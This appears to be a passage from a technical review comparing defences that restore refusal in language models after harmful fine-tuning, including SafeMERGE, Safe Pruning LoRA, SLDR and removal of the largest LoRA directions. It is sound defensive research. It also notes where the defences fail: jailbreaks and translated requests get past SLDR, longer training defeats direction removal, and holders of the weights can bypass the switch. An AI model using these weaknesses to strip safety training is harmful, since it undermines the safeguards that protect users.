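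Djuhera and colleagues chose SafeMERGE's thresholds using the same benchmarks on which they report results. For Llama-3.1, they also chose the threshold using a fifth of the data and got consistent results on the rest. They trained only on harmless tasks and tested only plainly worded requests, so these figures don't show how well SafeMERGE works against harmful training data or jailbreaks.

### Are the merged "layers" layers?

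Djuhera and colleagues report that SafeMERGE merges 28 "LoRA layers" in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in each Qwen model. The 34 Qwen layers can't be transformer layers, because those models have only 28.

The count is the number of adapted weight matrices. Djuhera and colleagues attached LoRA to the query and value matrices in each transformer layer, which gives 64 adapted matrices in a 32-layer Llama and 56 in a 28-layer Qwen. SafeMERGE therefore changes 44% of them in Llama-2, 45% in Llama-3.1 and 61% in the Qwen models.

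| Model | Merged matrices | Adapted matrices | Transformer layers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28 | 64 | 14 to 28 of 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 64 | 15 to 29 of 32 |
| Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 34 | 56 | 17 to 28 of 28 |

The lower number in the last column applies if the two matrices in a layer nearly always fail together, and the higher number if they rarely do. The paper gives the number of merged matrices but not their positions, so it provides no evidence that they form a band. If they do, the band is much wider than the one Li, Yao and colleagues published. Their nine-layer band for Llama-2 contains only 18 query and value matrices, so at least ten of the 28 that SafeMERGE merges lie outside it.

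It is also unclear how much the selection matters. Merging just eight matrices substantially reduced harmful responses, and merging more made the model safer still but somewhat less accurate. When Djuhera and colleagues selected matrices by Euclidean distance instead of cosine, 17.4% of Llama-3.1's responses were harmful and its accuracy fell to 42.1%.

They take this as support for the cosine test. But 42.1% is far below the 73.8% the model scored before any fine-tuning, so the blend must have damaged more than the newly learned mathematics. A better control would blend the safe adapter into the same number of randomly chosen matrices. If that worked nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from the safe adapter, and the cosine test would add little.

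### Deleting parts of the adapter

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, remove the suspect updates altogether, which returns those matrices to their original aligned weights. They use the exact projection $P_i$ onto the alignment subspace, the same formula as in AsFT, and measure how far each update lies from its projection:

$$d_i=\lVert \Delta W_i-P_i\,\Delta W_i\rVert_F,\qquad u_i=\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{\mathrm{IQR}(d)}\,(d_i-\bar d)$$

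Here $\bar d$ is the average distance over all layers, $\mathrm{IQR}(d)$ is the spread of the middle half of the distances, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances in that range. The method deletes layer $i$'s update if $u_i$ reaches a threshold. Ao and colleagues designed this score to compare large weight matrices more reliably than standard measures do.

The rescaling can't change which layers score highest, because it subtracts the same average from every distance and multiplies by the same constant. So deleting the ten highest-scoring layers is the same as deleting the ten with the largest unscaled distances.

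Plain distance and the cosine can select different layers because distance grows with the size of the update. In the two-layer example, the distances are 0.3 for layer A and 0.4 for layer B. If fine-tuning had changed layer A twice as much, by (0.8, 0.6), its cosine would still be 0.8 but its distance would be 0.6. Safe LoRA would still repair layer B and leave layer A unchanged, while Safe Pruning LoRA would delete layer A first. Pruning by distance tends to remove the largest updates, which may be the ones the task needs most.

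The exact projection may also have the same problem as in AsFT: if the alignment change has full rank, every distance is zero.

Ao and colleagues tested their method on harder data than Djuhera and colleagues used. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B on 1,000 dialogues with summaries plus 100 harmful examples. They also tried replacing the selected updates with their projections, as Safe LoRA does, instead of deleting them. This version had the lowest harmfulness score of all the fine-tuned models and kept good summary quality. Replacement was safer than deletion, which is slightly surprising because only deletion restores the original weights exactly. The part of an update that lies within the alignment subspace may therefore be harmless or even helpful.

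### A repair adapter with a switch

The SLDR method of Zhang and colleagues leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and trains a small repair adapter on top of it, rather than trying to find the harmful part of the update. The adapter is trained using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. It covers only the two layers with the highest and lowest scores in the signed scaling test. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these happen to be adjacent layers, 13 and 12.

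A repair adapter can interfere with the customer's task, so SLDR switches it on only for prompts that look malicious. For each prompt it takes the last-token vector at the layer with the highest score, scales it to length 1 to get $r(x)$, and compares it with reference prompts of both kinds:

$$S(x)=r(x)\cdot\big(\bar r_{\text{harmful}}-\bar r_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

The two averages come from the harmful and harmless reference prompts, with each vector scaled in the same way. The fine-tuned model answers with the repair adapter if $S(x)$ is above 0, and without it otherwise. The check adds about 0.02 seconds to a response that takes 0.31 seconds.

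The switch relies on the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which often remains after fine-tuning even when a probe's original cut-off stops working. SLDR computes its reference vectors in the repaired model, so its cut-off can change with the model.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on 1,000 examples of film-review sentiment, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. On average, Llama Guard rated 11.54% of the model's answers unsafe without a defence and 0.08% with SLDR. Task accuracy was almost the same, at 92.4% without a defence and 92.3% with SLDR. When all 1,000 training examples were harmful, SLDR reduced the share of unsafe answers from 36.7% to 0.2%.

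That last result involved far more harmful data than any layer freeze withstood, but the training was mild and did much less damage to the undefended model than Lee and colleagues' 100 harmful examples did. In a harsher test, which used full fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, SLDR had a harmful score of 1.1, compared with about 50 for two other defences.

Most of the tests used prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplied the harmful training data and, in an extended version, the repair data. On three other sets of harmful requests, SLDR's scores were slightly higher, between 1.0 and 1.8.

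SLDR was much less effective against disguised requests. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 18.2% of the time without a defence and 15.5% with SLDR, compared with 12.9% on the original aligned model. Requests translated into Zulu drew unsafe answers 66.8% of the time without a defence and 61.5% with SLDR. These figures don't show whether the switch failed to detect the prompts or the adapter failed to make the model refuse them.

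### The layers or the switch?

SLDR's success could come from its repair data, its choice of layers or its switch. Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of layers by training the repair adapter on different layers of two models.

| Layers with the repair adapter | Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe answers | Mistral-7B, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Lowest-scoring layer only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
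| Highest-scoring layer only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers | 0.9% | 0.2% |

These results don't support their conclusion that selecting both layers is essential. In Qwen, the highest-scoring layer alone did as well as the pair, and in Mistral the lowest-scoring layer alone did slightly better. Training other layers instead reduced Mistral's unsafe answers by 49.2 points, compared with 49.3 for the chosen pair. The gap was larger in Qwen, at 0.7 points, but that is only about seven answers if the test has 1,000 prompts, as scores in steps of 0.1 suggest.

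Almost any layers therefore seem good enough for this repair, which fits Zhao, Li and colleagues' results from editing single layers of Mistral.

The switch has a different role. On Llama-3.1 with 1,500 training examples, Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that leaves the repair adapter on for every prompt.

| | Unsafe answers, always on | Unsafe answers, with switch | Accuracy, always on | Accuracy, with switch |
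|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.1% | 0.4% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| News classification | 0.1% | 0.3% | 72.7% | 84.3% |

The adapter alone provides the safety, and the switch preserves performance on the customer's task, most clearly in news classification. Without the switch, the choice of layers might matter more, because some layers could interfere with the task less than others. Zhang and colleagues' layer comparison can't test this if the switch was on throughout, as their default settings imply.

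An accurate switch would also allow a simpler defence, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. If the customer fine-tuned with LoRA, a provider could turn the adapter off for malicious prompts and let the original aligned model answer them. That model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the BeaverTails prompts, so this defence could achieve most of the fall from 11.4% to nearly zero without repair data or safety layers.

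The switch must therefore be accurate, but its main test was easy. It perfectly separated the harmful requests in DirectHarm from news articles, which look nothing like them. Testing it on XSTest would show how often it mistakes harmless questions, such as how to kill a process, for malicious ones. The switch is also useful only when the provider runs the model, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

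### Projection compared with plain shrinkage

A projection always removes part of the update, so it might restore refusal only because it brings the model closer to the original. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples and repairing it in three ways. The first follows Safe LoRA, except that it divides $VV^{\top}$ by the square of $V$'s largest singular value so that the projection can't lengthen an update. The second scales each matrix's update to exactly the length it would have after that projection. The third projects onto random directions.

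The last two columns give refusal rates. The harmful training changed the attention and feed-forward matrices for five passes through the data in one set of runs, and only the attention matrices for three passes in the other.

| Repair | Share of the update's length left | Refusal, all matrices, five passes | Refusal, attention only, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection, threshold 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% |
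| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection of every matrix | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Equal shrinkage | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Random directions | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Projecting every matrix worked clearly better than equal shrinkage in both sets of runs, so the alignment directions contain useful information. But shrinkage alone restored a large share of the refusals, so any test of projection without a shrinkage control will overstate how much the alignment directions contribute. The random directions are a weaker control because they left much more of the update in place.

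Restoring matrices selectively made the repair worse. A threshold of 0.7 is close to the best values Djuhera and colleagues found for SafeMERGE on harmless tasks, but here it restored only 6–12% of refusals in the attention-only runs. The matrices that passed the cosine test evidently still contained enough of the harmful change to prevent refusal. SafeMERGE might do better at this threshold because it also adds safety training, but the test seems unreliable for deciding which parts of a harmfully trained model to leave alone.

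Repairing every matrix probably reduces task performance more than repairing only some. It leaves at most 17% of the update's length, so a customer could lose much of what the model had learned. These runs can't measure that loss, because the training data were entirely harmful and the model had no legitimate task to forget.

### Removing the largest directions

Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that uses neither the base model nor any safety data. A rank-16 LoRA update is a sum of 16 simple pieces, each with one input direction $v_j$, one output direction $u_j$ and a size $\sigma_j$. They sort the pieces by size and remove the largest two from every adapted matrix:

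$$\Delta W=\sum_{j=1}^{16}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W'=\sum_{j=3}^{16}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}$$

After short fine-tuning of only the attention matrices, this restored refusal on four checkpoints. Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B again refused every test request, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 76–100%. The runs used 5 to 100 harmful examples, and these figures include only runs where the harmful training had worked. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%, but those directions were also smaller, so this control doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of size.

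In the attention-only Llama runs with 100 harmful examples, the two largest directions held about 69% of the update's squared length, so removing them leaves roughly 56% of its length. Removing them restored more refusals than shrinking the whole update to 17% of its length or less. The damage must therefore depend much more on a few directions within the matrices than on how far the weights have moved overall. Since this repair treats every layer alike, its success doesn't depend on finding safety layers.

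The repaired models were not overcautious either. Averaged over 12 runs on three of the checkpoints, they refused 0.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 3.5% for the originals. They refused 94.0% of AdvBench requests, close to the original 95.5%. Recovery was less complete on HarmBench, where they refused 81.3% compared with 88.2% originally, and on StrongREJECT, where they refused 81.8% compared with 93.8%.

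The repair works less well when the harmful training changes more matrices or runs longer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three passes of training on the attention matrices, but 74% when training also changed the feed-forward matrices. Longer training on all these matrices reduced the recovery further.

| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
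| Refusal after removing two directions | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

The two largest directions accounted for 50% of the update's squared length after one pass and 61% after eight. But the whole update also grew, and by a rough calculation the part left after the repair was about three times as long after eight passes as after one. That remainder may be enough to suppress refusal on its own. A customer could easily train for eight passes for ordinary reasons, and an adversary who knows about this repair can defeat it deliberately.

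Removing more directions helps in some cases. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on datasets of 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful, again training only the attention matrices for three passes. Removing the four largest directions restored refusal to 98–100% in all nine runs without increasing over-refusal. Freezing the first 18 layers had mostly failed with 15 or 35 harmful examples.

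How much of the benefit of fine-tuning the customer loses depends on the measure. When Lee and colleagues removed only as many directions as each of the nine models needed, the models kept 98% of their improvement in the probability assigned to correct answers, but only 28% of their improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their written answers matched the reference answers. A customer would notice the loss in ROUGE-L more, because it shows that the model has largely gone back to answering as it did before fine-tuning.

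The number of directions to remove varied between one and four, and statistics about the update's shape did not predict it. Removing directions requires no further training, so a provider can find the right number by experiment. It could remove one, then two, then four, and each time measure refusal and performance on the customer's task.
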